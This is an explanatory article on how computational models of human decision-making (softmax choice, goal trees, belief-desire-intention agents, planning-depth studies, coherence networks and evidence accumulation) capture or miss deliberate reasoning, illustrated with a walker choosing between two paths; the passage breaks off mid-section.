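# Deliberate reasoning in computational models of human choice

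## What deliberate reasoning is and how a model can misjudge it

A computational model of human choice is a set of equations, or a program, that takes a description of a person's situation and returns what the person is likely to do. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists build these models to explain behaviour, and computer scientists also build them so that machines can infer what people want. The models differ considerably in how far they allow for deliberate reasoning. Deliberate reasoning, or deliberation, is the effortful comparison of options or goals before choosing. It is usually conscious and depends on working memory, which holds a small amount of information in mind for seconds at a time.

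A woman out walking comes to a fork in the path. The left branch leads to a lake and the right to a village. She stops, thinks and turns left. A very simple model of this choice contains only the two options and a number for how often she goes left. A fuller model could also include her goal, what she knows about the two paths, a comparison of them, and the pause. Or it could include that she went left last week and enjoyed it, in which case the thinking may have made no difference. Someone who sees only the turn cannot tell which of these models is right.

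### Three senses of "deliberate"

Calling her choice deliberate might mean that she was conscious of making it, that it took effort, or that she reached it by working out where each path would lead. The three usually occur together, and theories of choice have tended to group them. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* traces the division of action into two kinds back to William James and finds it in at least three fields, each with its own models. Researchers on executive control separate automatic from controlled action, those on reward learning separate habits from goal-directed behaviour, and those on judgment separate a fast "System 1" from a more thorough "System 2".

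A person can think consciously without reasoning deliberately. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They are conscious of the question and of their answer, but the answer came to them automatically. Shea and Frith (2016), in *Dual-process theories and consciousness*, use this puzzle to distinguish whether a person is conscious of the material that a mental process works on from whether the process itself is automatic or under deliberate control.

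People also often exert mental effort without weighing outcomes. In an experiment that Shea and Frith discuss, people glimpsed a word such as "table" and then had to complete "tab" to make a different word, such as "taboo". Holding back "table" takes effort and is harder during a second task, but it doesn't involve comparing consequences.

The least obvious case is working out consequences without effort. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2015), people played a game in which each opening choice led, 70% of the time, to one particular pair of further choices. Playing well required reasoning about where an opening choice would lead. Newcomers reasoned this way less when they also had to keep two numbers in mind, but players who had already practised the game for two days showed no such drop. Economides and colleagues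 leave open the possibility that practised players do the same calculation at the end of the previous round, when they have less to do, so practice may partly shift the effort to another time.

The senses are not fully independent, though. Shea and Frith could not point to a clear case of effortful, controlled thinking about material the person was unaware of, and they suspect that deliberation and consciousness are closely linked. Longer lists of features make a theory of two types of thinking harder to defend. *Dual Process Theory* points out that six either-or features allow 64 combinations, and such a theory needs almost all of them not to occur.

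### Too little deliberation, and too much

The clearest way for a model to underweight deliberation is to leave it out. Suppose the model of the walker stores how pleasant each path was on earlier walks and repeats the choices that turned out well. Researchers call this model-free control, as opposed to model-based control, which works out the consequences of each choice. The model may well predict "left", but nothing in it represents the pause.

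A model can also include deliberation but understate its share of behaviour. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, Masatlioglu and Vu (2025) propose a formula in which a deliberate system picks the best option with probability α, and a noisy intuitive system chooses the rest of the time. Suppose a walker chooses seven in ten turns by deliberating, but the fitted α is 0.2. The model then attributes eight in ten turns to intuition, when the true share is three in ten.

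A model can also capture the effects of deliberation under the wrong label, such as noise. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) examined choices that earlier work had attributed to random exploration and found that neural networks could predict them better than the traditional formula, so some of the apparent randomness had a pattern. Not all of it did, since choices made with more of the game left to play stayed harder to predict whatever information the networks were given. A pattern need not come from deliberation either, but a modeller who has already dismissed the variation as noise will not check whether it does.

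A modeller can also mistake deliberate reasoning for after-the-fact justification. *Rationalization is rational* (2022) describes rationalization as ordinary reasoning in reverse, where a person acts first and then infers from the action the beliefs that would have made it sensible. If the walker thought "I wanted to see the lake" only after she had turned left, a modeller is right to leave that wish out of the causes of her choice. Leaving it out is a mistake if the wish did make her turn. The two cases are easy to confuse because deliberation can both produce a choice and justify it. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* lists justifying responses as one of deliberation's four functions, along with generating responses, controlling them and regulation.

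The opposite mistake is to assume more thinking than took place. A commuter who has turned left every morning for ten years is probably not comparing the lake with the village, so a model in which she searches both routes would overstate her reasoning. Even a pause is weak evidence that she is deliberating, since she may have stopped to tie a shoelace.

Hommel (2019), in *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control*, would reject dividing the credit for an action between will and habit. Hommel argues that almost every action is both willed and habitual, because an intention prepares the action in one phase of planning and automatic processes help carry it out in another. The walker decides to go to the lake, for example, and then follows the bend automatically. This seems a sound objection to asking what percentage of one particular turn was deliberate. It has less force against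 a number like α, which describes how often, over many turns, deliberation determined the choice.

### Predicting a choice and describing how it came about

A model can predict that a walker will go left at a fork nine times in ten without describing how she decides. A process model tries to describe that as well. *From DDMs to DNNs* (2023) characterises process models as describing how a decision emerges over time, from sensory input to movement. The standard examples are evidence accumulation models, in which noisy support for each option builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person acts. Separate parameters represent an initial leaning towards one side, how fast the support builds, and how cautious the person is. Such a model has to predict correctly how long the walker stands at the fork as well as which way she goes.

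Good prediction does not show that a model has the process right. Centaur is a large language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. A critical commentary, also titled *Centaur*, reports that the model predicts those choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments, but objects that predicting behaviour does not amount to explaining it. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on four tasks by deleting the task instructions or replacing them with an instruction to always answer "J". A person would not have known what to do in the first case and would have answered "J" throughout in the second. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. Its predictions got worse, so the instructions have some effect, but much of its success must come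 from patterns in the sequences of answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

Accuracy scores can also be too coarse to separate a right account from a wrong one. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) fitted several models to decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. Some of these decisions came from simulated decision-makers, whose method the researchers knew because they had written it. For one simulated decision-maker, a two-stage model came closest to the true method and scored 0.76, while a standard logistic model missed parts of the method and still scored 0.74.

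### The Boltzmann choice rule

The commonest formula for imperfect choice in machine learning is the Boltzmann choice rule, also known as softmax. It makes better options more likely without making them certain:

P(a) is proportional to exp(β × value of a)

The probability of choosing an option is exp(β × its value) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all the options. The parameter β, which is zero or more, sets how reliably the person picks the best option. If the left path is worth 1 to the walker, the right path is worth 0, and β is 2, then left gets exp(2) = 7.39 and right gets exp(0) = 1, so she goes left with probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. She goes left 50% of the time when β is 0, 62% when it is 0.5, and more than 99% when it is 5. Only the difference between the values matters, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the probabilities.

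*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential, following an argument that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. The derivation assumes that the ratio of two paths' probabilities depends only on the difference in their values, whatever other paths exist. With three or more paths, the ratio for a difference of 3 must then equal the ratio for a difference of 1 times the ratio for a difference of 2. If better paths must also be likelier, only an exponential meets this requirement.

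The assumption fails when options resemble each other, as Pitis acknowledges. If a second, identical path to the lake is added beside the first, the rule gives the village a probability of 1/15.78, or 6%, down from 12%. But a walker choosing between the lake and the village would not change her mind because of the extra path.

The formula is also not specific to one account of the mind. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) lists three independent origins: Luce's axiom, the economist Daniel McFadden's 1974 model (in which people choose the best option after random disturbances to the options' values), and the physics of heat. Masatlioglu and Vu use Luce's version only for intuition and model deliberation as flawless maximizing. In their formula, a walker who deliberates 76% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin also goes left with probability 0.88. The two descriptions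 are indistinguishable at a single fork, although Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choices from varied sets of two and three options determine their own model's parameters.

### What β mixes together

In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) treat β as the "resources of deliberation" that a person has available. They gave 30 people visual puzzles with eight possible answers, one of them correct, and cut each puzzle off after 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. The fitted β rose steadily with the time allowed, so haste does lower β, at least when the task stays the same and only the time limit changes. The experiment also showed a flaw in the plain rule, which assumes that a person with no time to think is equally likely to choose any answer. Participants fell back on answers that had often been right before, and a version of the rule that included these learned preferences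 fitted clearly better (an average error of 0.035 bits against 0.050).

The reverse inference, from a low β to a lack of thought, is much less safe. For example, three walkers might each go left on 62 days out of 100 when, as far as the modeller knows, left is better by 1. All three would get a β of about 0.5, but for different reasons. The first is always in a hurry. The second has a bad map and often mistakes one path for the other. The third thinks hard every time and goes right on the 38 days when rain has flooded the lake path, but the modeller forgot to record the flooding.

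The literature recognises each of these cases, but seldom all of them together. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) separates limits on how well people process information from mistakes in their picture of the world, which roughly correspond to the hurried walker and the one with the bad map. For the careful walker, *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* acknowledges that a β near zero can reflect random choice, exploration, or a model that fails to capture what participants were doing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that a number for value alone leaves out the reasons for which people act, whatever β is set to.

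In their training experiment, Economides and colleagues used a model with one parameter for how much players relied on working out consequences and another, β, for how consistent their choices were. When practised players also had to remember numbers, the first parameter held steady and β fell. Their choices became more erratic, but as far as the model could measure, they reasoned about consequences as much as before.

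The rule also can't separate how much a person cares about an outcome from how reliably they choose, because it multiplies value by β. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* calls them "two sides of the same coin". For a one-second puzzle, Ortega and Stocker had to fix β at 1 to give their equations a unique solution.

### From the choice back to the goal

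An observer often wants to run the rule in reverse to infer the walker's goal from an observed action. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying how plausible each goal was beforehand by how likely that goal made the action, then rescaling the results to add up to one.

Suppose the lake and the village are equally likely goals, and whichever she has in mind makes the matching path better by 1. With β = 2, a walker bound for the lake goes left with probability 0.88 and one bound for the village does so with probability 0.12. She turns left. The probability that she wants the lake is

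(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

The two figures match because the starting odds are even. If only one walker in five heads for the lake, the same left turn raises the probability that a walker is going there from 20% to 65%.

Surprising choices are more informative about a person's preferences. In the textbook chapter *Social cognition*, one person picks a peach, an apple and an orange over a banana, and another picks a peach over the other three fruits. If both like all fruit equally, the rule gives the first choice a probability of 0.88 and the second 0.12. If they like peaches four times as much as any other fruit, the probabilities become 0.99 and 0.73. This preference makes the second choice about six times more likely but barely changes the probability of the first.

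These inferences depend on the assumed model of how the person chooses. If the walker turns left from habit wherever she is going, both goals make "left" equally likely, and the observer should stay at 50%. An observer who assumes she weighed the paths will be 88% sure without good reason. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who could see only a few steps ahead and so headed for a nearby reward, unaware of a distant one. A model that treated this person as a Boltzmann chooser who had considered both rewards inferred that they valued the near one almost as much as the far one, or more. Across the simulations, using the wrong model of the chooser harmed inference far more than the choosers' own flaws did.

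### Four views

Researchers disagree about how much deliberation affects choice, and there are four main views. One treats choice as a search through a goal tree, in which a main goal branches into subgoals and the actions that would achieve them, and the person's character shapes the search. Another holds that a few fitted numbers, including β, can stand in for the reasoning. A third treats conscious choice as secondary. In its player–character model, a hidden optimizing process (the player) shapes the conscious self (the character), whose stated reasons are not the real causes of action. The fourth holds that deliberate reasoning changes what people choose, so a model without it will get some choices wrong.

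"Character" has two meanings here. In the goal-tree view, it means stable traits, such as patience or caution, that help predict what someone will do across situations. In the player–character model, it means the conscious self, which does little of the choosing in that model.

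## The view that choice is a search through goals, shaped by character

Some of the oldest computer models of human thought consist almost entirely of deliberation. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program intended to solve logic problems and puzzles by the steps a person would use. It chose each step by reasoning back from a goal, and many later models of choice work in the same way. People who hold this view think that critics who say models leave out reasoning overlook this tradition, in which anyone can read every step of the reasoning in the program.

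### Means-ends analysis

The General Problem Solver uses means-ends analysis. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. The program repeats these steps for each new goal until it reaches an action it can take immediately.

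Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The parent needs to reduce the distance to the school, and a car can do that. But the car needs a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so the parent phones the shop. An observer who saw only the phone call would need to know the whole chain of goals to understand why the parent made it.

In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while they worked on logic proofs, number puzzles and chess positions, and compared the transcripts with the steps of their programs. Many of the steps matched. Matching steps are better evidence that the programs reason as people do than matching answers would be, though this assumes that what people say while thinking reflects how they think.

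In *Problem Solving and Learning*, John Anderson (1993) accepts means-ends analysis as a general description of how human cognition is organised, but argues that it needs an addition. A search procedure alone does not explain why people solve problems differently or improve with practice, so Anderson's own theory, ACT*, gives each mental rule a strength. He compares the role of these rules to that of the stimulus-response bond in older theories of learning, which means that his version of the search view includes something much like habit within the individual steps.

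### Goal trees in POLITICS

The parent in Newell and Simon's example has one goal, but most people have several, which conflict with each other and with other people's goals. *The Counterplanning Process* (Carbonell, 1979) describes POLITICS, a program that deals with both kinds of conflict. The program reads a short account of an international event and answers questions about it from the standpoint of a particular ideology, which it stores as a goal tree. The tree records which goals serve other goals and which matter more.

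In one run, Carbonell gave the program the conservative American goal tree and the sentence "The US Congress is expected to approve the Panama Canal treaty." The program inferred that approval meant a vote in favour, that the treaty would take effect, and that control of the canal would pass from the United States to Panama. It compared this outcome with the goals in the tree and inferred that the change would reduce American military strength and the ability to deter the Soviet Union, and would activate a Soviet goal of controlling the canal. When asked what the United States should do, it produced the answer that Congress should vote against the treaty.

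In the conservative tree, the Soviet Union's main goal is world domination, and the United States' main goal is to contain communism through a strong defence. In the liberal tree, both countries' main goal is world peace, and humanitarian goals rank above a strong defence. The reasoning procedure is the same for both trees and consists mainly of about forty general strategies for handling conflict, which Carbonell found sufficient for most situations.

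One of these strategies is to threaten something the opponent cares about more. A prisoner who wants to escape might convince the guard that the prison is about to blow up, so that the guard flees and leaves the door unwatched. The strategy only works if the prisoner knows that the guard values staying alive more than keeping prisoners in. The ranking of goals is therefore important both for choosing one's own actions and for predicting someone else's.

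The program's answers about the canal sound like those of an American conservative of the late 1970s. Carbonell wrote the goal tree that produced them, however, so they are more a demonstration than a test. They show that reasoning over ranked goals can generate recognisable political opinions, but not whether actual conservatives reached theirs in the same way.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

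A person who reconsidered every goal at every moment would get little done. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argues that intentions exist partly to prevent this. The walker at the fork can want to go to both the lake and the village. Once she intends to go to the lake, the question is settled unless something important changes. She stops comparing the two places and starts thinking about what to bring. Her intention also rules out conflicting options, such as meeting a friend in the village at three, so she doesn't have to consider them.

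Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this idea into a software design called the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. In the version in *BDI Agents* (1995), the agent repeats a loop. It generates options from recent events, deliberates about which to adopt, adds those to its intentions and carries out a step. It then takes in any new events and drops intentions that it has fulfilled or that have become impossible.

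Programmers often arrange such an agent's knowledge as a goal-plan tree. Each goal branches into alternative plans, any one of which would achieve it, and each plan branches into subgoals. To carry out the plan it chooses, the agent must achieve all of that plan's subgoals.

The BDI agent's loop has a step labelled "deliberate", but how much reasoning happens there depends on the programmer. In some widely used BDI languages, the default is to take the first plan on the list whose conditions hold, so an agent that uses the default does almost no deliberating at that step.

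### A small tree, and how to search it

Suppose the walker's main goal is a good day out. It has three subgoals, in order of importance: to swim, to get home before dark, and to eat. The left path leads to the lake, the only place she can swim, and the right path leads to the village, the only place she can eat. The sun sets in two hours. Going to the lake and then home takes three hours, and going to the village and then home takes one.

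A simple search takes the most important subgoal, finds a path that serves it, and checks whether that path conflicts with a more important one. If it does, the search discards the path and moves to the next subgoal. Otherwise, the walker sets off. Here the search begins with swimming, her most important subgoal, which requires taking the left path to the lake. That path means getting home in the dark, but she cares more about the swim, so she goes left.

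Someone could check the parts of this explanation for her turn. The model predicts that she would go right if she learned that the lake was closed to swimmers, but that she would still go left if she learned that the village café was closed. A record of how often she has gone left supports neither prediction.

### Traits as changes to the tree

In *Towards a Process Model of Human Personality Traits* (1980), Carbonell extended goal trees from ideology to personality. He derived traits from goal trees, social prototypes and planning strategies. He started with an ordinary person's goals, ranked in their usual order, and treated many traits as departures from that order. An ambitious person, for example, ranks success higher than most people do.

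Caution works the same way on the walker's tree. Suppose a cautious walker has the same three subgoals but puts getting home before dark first, then swimming, then eating. Getting home in time requires a trip of under two hours. The search again considers the left path for swimming, but now discards it because it would get her home too late. The right path lets her eat and still get home in time, so she goes right. Only the order of two goals has changed, not the facts or the procedure.

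Some traits concern how a person plans rather than what she wants. A careless walker might have the same goals as the cautious walker, ranked in the same order, but fail to check how long the lake trip takes. She thinks of swimming, sees the left path and takes it. From the outside she looks just like the bold first walker, who knew it would be dark and didn't mind. But if someone at the fork mentioned when the sun sets, only the careless walker would change her mind.

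Social prototypes are shared ideas about kinds of people. An observer who hears that the walker is a keen outdoor swimmer can guess how she ranks her goals without watching her choose anything. This is quick, but the accuracy of the prediction depends on the accuracy of the stereotype.

Knowing how someone ranks their goals also helps to predict betrayal. Carbonell gives a two-line story in which the outlaw Jesse James and Bill Morgan join forces to rob a payroll train. Their goals conflict because both want all the money, but neither can rob the train alone, so a reader would expect them to split it. A reader who also knows how James ranks his goals may expect treachery. When the story continues, James shoots Morgan and takes everything.

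This view risks being circular. If an observer calls the walker cautious only because she went right, her caution can't explain why she went right. The trait helps explain her choice only if it also predicts her choices in other situations, such as turning back when she sees storm clouds. There is some evidence that people understand traits in roughly this way. In one rating study, people judged a behaviour more typical of a trait the better it served the goals they associated with that trait. But this finding is about how people think about character, and it would hold even if character had little effect on choice.

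Designers of fictional characters have continued to use this idea. Miceli and Cesta (1997), in *Personality-driven social behaviors in believable agents*, represent helpers' different personalities as different clusters of ranked goals, together with preferences among plans. Holmes and Winston, in *Character-building stories*, instead infer a character's motives and constraints from what the character did and the alternatives the character passed up. Similarly, in the walker's tree, going left is stronger evidence of her love of swimming if she knew she could have been home by a fire in an hour.

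### Character without reasoning

A model can also learn a person's character from data, without anyone writing down a goal. The best-known example is ToMnet, a neural network that Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues presented in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). It learns from the behaviour of simple artificial agents that move around a small grid containing walls and coloured objects. One part, the character net, compresses an agent's behaviour in past episodes into a short list of numbers. Another part summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A third uses both to predict the agent's next move and which object it will eventually take.

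In some experiments, ToMnet observed planning agents, each of which had its own preferences among the objects and computed its best route through the grid. ToMnet learned to predict them well, even though it has no component that lists goals or compares routes. In other experiments, an agent could see only part of the grid, and the researchers swapped objects outside its view. ToMnet predicted that the agent would often head for where the object used to be, much as a person unaware of the swap would.

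With ToMnet, nobody has to guess the agent's goals in advance, as Carbonell had to for the conservative. A single network can handle agents that plan, agents that move at random and agents with poor eyesight. Inverse planning infers goals by assuming a particular model of how the agent plans, whereas ToMnet can learn whatever regularities the behaviour contains, including ones its designers would not have thought to include.

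With a learned profile, the only explanation for why the walker went left is a list of numbers. If the bold walker and the careless one had made the same turns, they would have the same profile, so the model could not predict that a remark about the sunset would stop only one of them. It might learn to predict this if its training data included many such remarks. The goal tree can make the prediction without examples, because it follows from what each walker wants and whether she checked.

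ToMnet's weights must contain some stand-in for the agents' planning. It predicted their behaviour in layouts it had not seen, which a record of their old routes could not do. But that stand-in is hard to interpret and may fail in unexpected situations, as Centaur did when Liu and Ding changed its instructions.

Goal-tree models have the reverse weakness, which Carbonell acknowledges in discussing the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Few people predicted the embargo, but almost everyone understood afterwards that it threatened something the United States valued more than helping Israel. Carbonell concludes that a program for understanding events should note that two parties are in conflict, wait to see what they do, and then find the strategy that fits. It shouldn't generate every possible plan in advance. A model that works this way explains events well but may predict very little.

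### Measuring the search

None of this shows that people search. If they do, they must leave most possibilities unexamined, because the number grows so fast with each step ahead. A chess player has about thirty moves available at each turn, so looking four moves ahead means considering 810,000 sequences. Experiments can look for signs of what people skip.

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) built a game in which players saw six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed amount. The possible amounts were gains of 140 and 20, a loss of 20, and a large loss, which was 70 for one group of 15 people, 100 for a group of 16 and 140 for another group of 15. On each round, a player started in a random box and had between two and eight moves to earn as much as possible. With eight moves, there are 256 possible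 sequences. On half the rounds, players had to enter the whole sequence before moving, so they couldn't react to each box as they reached it.

A model that searched every sequence to the end correctly predicted 77% of players' moves. The fit improved when Huys and colleagues gave the search some probability of stopping early at each step, and this version did far better than a model of habit. The fit improved again when the model had a separate probability of stopping after a large loss. For 40 of the 46 players, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. Huys and colleagues call this pruning, because the player cuts off the branch beyond the loss without looking at it.

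A three-move example shows the effect. One route loses 70, loses 20 and then wins 140, for a total of +50. The other loses 20, wins 20 and loses 20, for a total of −20. In the model, a player who stops looking ahead counts the rest of the route as zero. A player who stops after the large loss half the time values the first route at −70 + 0.5 × (−20 + 140) = −10, and still prefers it to the second. A player who stops there three times in four values it at −40, and so prefers the worse route.

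Pruning had more effect in longer problems. Players in the group with a large loss of 70 usually took the better route when the problem was only three moves long. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain that followed.

Huys and colleagues compared the three groups to test whether players pruned because it was sensible. In the group with a loss of 140, pruning cost players nothing, because some equally good route always avoided the large loss. In the other two groups it cost them money, most of all where the loss was 70. The estimated tendency to prune did not differ between groups, and Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex triggered by large losses. Players also weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but that did not account for the pruning.

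Another reflex appeared when players had one move left. From one box, they could gain 20 or lose 20, and the losing move led to a box from which they could have won 140 on a longer round. Players made the losing move about 40% of the time, even though they had no moves left to collect the 140. In 91% of choices, a model with pruning and this kind of learned attraction gave the higher probability to the move the player actually made. The researchers had fitted the model to choices from the same experiment, so this figure does not show how well it would predict the behaviour of new players.

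The experiment supports the search view over a pure habit model, although the process that determined where the search stopped was much less deliberate than the rest of it. Among these healthy volunteers, those with more symptoms of low mood pruned more after large losses, which suggests that where a person stops thinking may vary with temperament.

Bas van Opheusden and colleagues, in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), measured how far ahead people look in a richer game, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four rows and nine columns. Their model scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row with a gap. It builds a search tree by exploring the most promising moves first, prunes poor branches, and sometimes overlooks a feature. They fitted the model to each player's moves and used the size of the search to estimate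 planning depth. In a laboratory study, the planning depth of 30 people rose as they improved over five sessions. They found the same link between skill and depth in data from more than a million users of a mobile version.

Planning depth in that study is a property of the fitted model, so a player who had only learned to recognise good positions might appear to search further. The researchers had some protection against this mistake because the model separates how well a player scores positions from how far the player searches, and because they also used it to predict response times and eye movements. Economides and colleagues' findings about practice also suggest that deeper search does not necessarily take more effort.

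In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022), Frederick Callaway and colleagues tried to make planning visible by having players choose a route through a branching diagram whose rewards were hidden. Players paid a small fee each time they clicked to reveal a reward, and their clicks showed which parts of the diagram they considered and in what order. The researchers also computed the best policy for clicking, given the fee. Players came broadly close to this policy, though they departed from it in systematic ways. They also adapted to different layouts of rewards in a way that no single rule of thumb could match. However, the experiment explicitly charged players for planning, and people may be less sensible about effort when they aren't charged for it.

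Two later studies suggest that people often search very little. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), Mattia Eluchans and colleagues gave people problems that required planning to depths of one to eight subgoals. People tended to begin with a plan that was only as deep as the problem needed. In *People use fast, flat goal-directed simulation to reason about novel problems* (2025), Katherine Collins and colleagues studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all new to them. The model that best matched beginners' moves and judgments simulated a few quick continuations without deep search, and it did much better than models of expert play.

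These results are fairly consistent. People look ahead, and they look further with practice and when a problem demands it, but they also stop early, only sometimes for good reasons. A model therefore needs some search to capture much of what experts do, but a full tree search would overestimate how much beginners think.

### Who chooses the goals?

In all of these experiments, the researchers told people what to aim for, either to earn points or to get four in a row. The main objection to the models is that they also fix the goals at the top of the tree before the reasoning starts, so they represent only reasoning about how to get what one wants. The walker, for example, can work out that she must go to the lake to swim, but she can't ask herself whether she still cares about swimming.

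In *Where Do Goals Come From*, Carbonell (1982) objected that the field's planning programs, including POLITICS, which Carbonell had described three years earlier, do nothing until someone gives them a goal, pursue only that goal, and then sit idle. A program stacking blocks would continue through an emergency because nothing in it could produce the goal of dealing with the emergency. Carbonell proposed a goal generator that runs in the background, monitors the world and the agent's internal state, and interrupts conscious reasoning when it finds a threat or a need. The reasoner could then adopt a new goal, reorder its existing goals or ignore the interruption.

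Carbonell listed five sources of goals: other goals that they serve, drives such as hunger, living among people, enjoyment, and deliberate reasoning. A camper who hasn't seen a bear but works out that a grizzly could have caused the mess at the campsite acquires the goal of staying safe. Someone who decides on a career after long thought acquires a goal that may last for decades. Carbonell says that such career goals are not just means to some earlier goal, so means-ends analysis could not have produced them. But the list includes no procedure by which reasoning could create such a goal.

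BDI agents decide which of their desires to pursue and can abandon an intention, but a programmer usually supplies the desires. In some story-writing programs, characters also acquire new goals. Shirvani and Ware's *On Automatically Motivating Story Characters* proposes a model in which characters adopt goals automatically, under the influence of emotions, relationships and social norms, and then choose between plans according to personality. These goals come from causes outside deliberation, so the model still doesn't represent a character who thinks about what to want.

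### Deliberation that adopts and drops goals

The cognitive scientist Paul Thagard and the philosopher Elijah Millgram tried to fill this gap in the 1990s with a theory they call deliberative coherence. They argue that people choose a whole set of actions and goals that fit together, rather than choosing actions one at a time to serve fixed ends. People may drop a goal that fits badly with the rest. Two actions or goals cohere if one helps bring about the other, and they conflict if it is hard or impossible to combine them. Some goals also have a priority of their own, for instance because of biological need or upbringing. Even these can lose influence, as when an ascetic's spiritual goals make food less important.

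Their program, DECO, represents each action and goal as a unit in a network. A unit's activation ranges from −1 to 1, with positive values meaning acceptance and negative values rejection. Positive links join items that cohere, and negative links join items that conflict. One unit is always fully active and feeds activation to the goals that have priority of their own. All the other units start at zero. The program then repeatedly updates them together until their values stop changing, which takes fewer than 100 rounds.

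The walker's choice makes a small network. Give swimming, getting home before dark and eating a priority of 0.5 each. Link swimming to the left path, and link the other two goals to the right path, all with strength 1. Link the two paths to each other with strength −1. To update a unit, multiply the activation of each neighbour by the strength of the link and add up the results to get n. With one standard updating rule and a suitable rate of decay, the unit settles at

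n / (|n| + 0.5)

The right path settles at 0.81 and the left path at −0.68, so she goes to the village. Getting home and eating both settle at 0.72. Swimming began with the same priority as these two goals but settles at −0.27, so she also stops wanting to swim. Swimming receives 0.5 from the special unit and −0.68 from the rejected path, a total of −0.18, and −0.18 / 0.68 is about −0.27.

When swimming has a priority of 1, she still goes right, but swimming settles at 0.60, and she walks to the village wishing she were in the lake. A goal tree with a fixed order would produce the same turn in both cases and could not represent the difference between her two states of mind.

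Thagard and Millgram's example is a decision theorist with a job offer from Harvard. Three goals have priority of their own: increasing scientific understanding, keeping his family happy and keeping himself happy. Others, such as prestige, salary, comfort and excitement, matter because they contribute to these. The network's result is to accept the job, and the goal of personal comfort weakens because it conflicts with excitement. If comfort for him and his family also has priority of its own, the result is to turn the job down.

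The theory also allows a goal to follow from an action. Someone who already runs every day might adopt the goal of running a marathon because it fits that habit. A lecturer torn between teaching and research might decide to write a book based on a course, which serves both and reduces the conflict. This reverses the order in a means-ends model, where the goal comes first, but it fits a coherence model because the links between goals and actions work in both directions.

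This only partly answers the objection. DECO can raise, lower and drop goals during a decision, which a fixed tree cannot do. But it can adopt the marathon and the book only if they are already in the network, and Thagard and Millgram say that the program does not address where new goals come from. The link strengths are also largely guesses. For the Harvard decision, Thagard and Millgram set most of them to 1 because they lacked the details, and the result depends on which goals the modeller treats as priorities.

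Thagard and Millgram's program, DECO, has a further limitation as a model of deliberate reasoning. In a goal tree, each step corresponds to something the walker might say to herself, such as "that would get me home after dark." DECO has no such steps, because its units all change together until they settle. The same arithmetic could describe a mind that weighs its goals consciously or one that weighs them unconsciously, as in the player–character model. DECO represents a change of mind about what to want, but it leaves out the train of thought that might have led to that change.

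## The view that reasoning can be compressed into a few numbers

Many modellers think a model of choice need only represent how much thinking a person does and how reliably it works, so they would not object that DECO leaves out her train of thought. An economist forecasting bids at an auction can't find out each bidder's reasoning, but can estimate how far bidders usually think ahead of one another and how often they make mistakes. The same few numbers can describe choices between snacks, gambles or paths, whereas modellers have to write a new goal tree for each situation. Researchers can also compare the numbers across people and test them on choices not used to fit them.

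β is a number of this kind, though it mixes hurry, bad information and facts the modeller forgot to record. Modellers have tried to do better in two ways. Some use the time a choice takes as well as the choice itself, and others count the steps of reasoning that people take in games.

### Evidence accumulation

In an evidence accumulation model, the walker at the fork keeps a running total that starts at zero. Positive totals favour the lake and negative ones favour the village. The total moves at an average rate called the drift, and random noise pushes it up and down. When the total reaches a threshold, at +1 or −1, she stops deliberating and takes the matching path.

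Suppose the lake is the better choice, the drift is 0.5 and the noise is 1. In each hundredth of a time unit, the drift adds 0.005 to the total, while the noise typically moves it up or down by 0.1. Over short stretches the noise has the larger effect, but the drift always pushes the same way, so its effect builds up. Sometimes the noise carries the total to −1 first, and she goes to the village.

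If the total starts halfway between the thresholds, two formulas give the results:

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × drift × threshold / noise²))

mean time = (threshold / drift) × tanh(drift × threshold / noise²)

The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large. With thresholds at ±1, the walker goes to the lake 73% of the time, after 0.92 time units on average. With thresholds at ±2, she goes there 88% of the time but takes 3.05 time units on average. Her extra caution cuts her mistakes by more than half but more than triples her thinking time.

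The first formula is the Boltzmann choice rule in another form. If the drift is half the difference in value between the two paths, β equals the threshold. The second formula gives the decision time, which can differ between walkers whose choices alone would give them the same β. A walker with a drift of 0.25 and thresholds at ±2 also chooses the lake 73% of the time, but takes 3.70 units instead of 0.92. She could be the walker with the bad map, taking her time over poor information, and the faster one could be the walker in a hurry.

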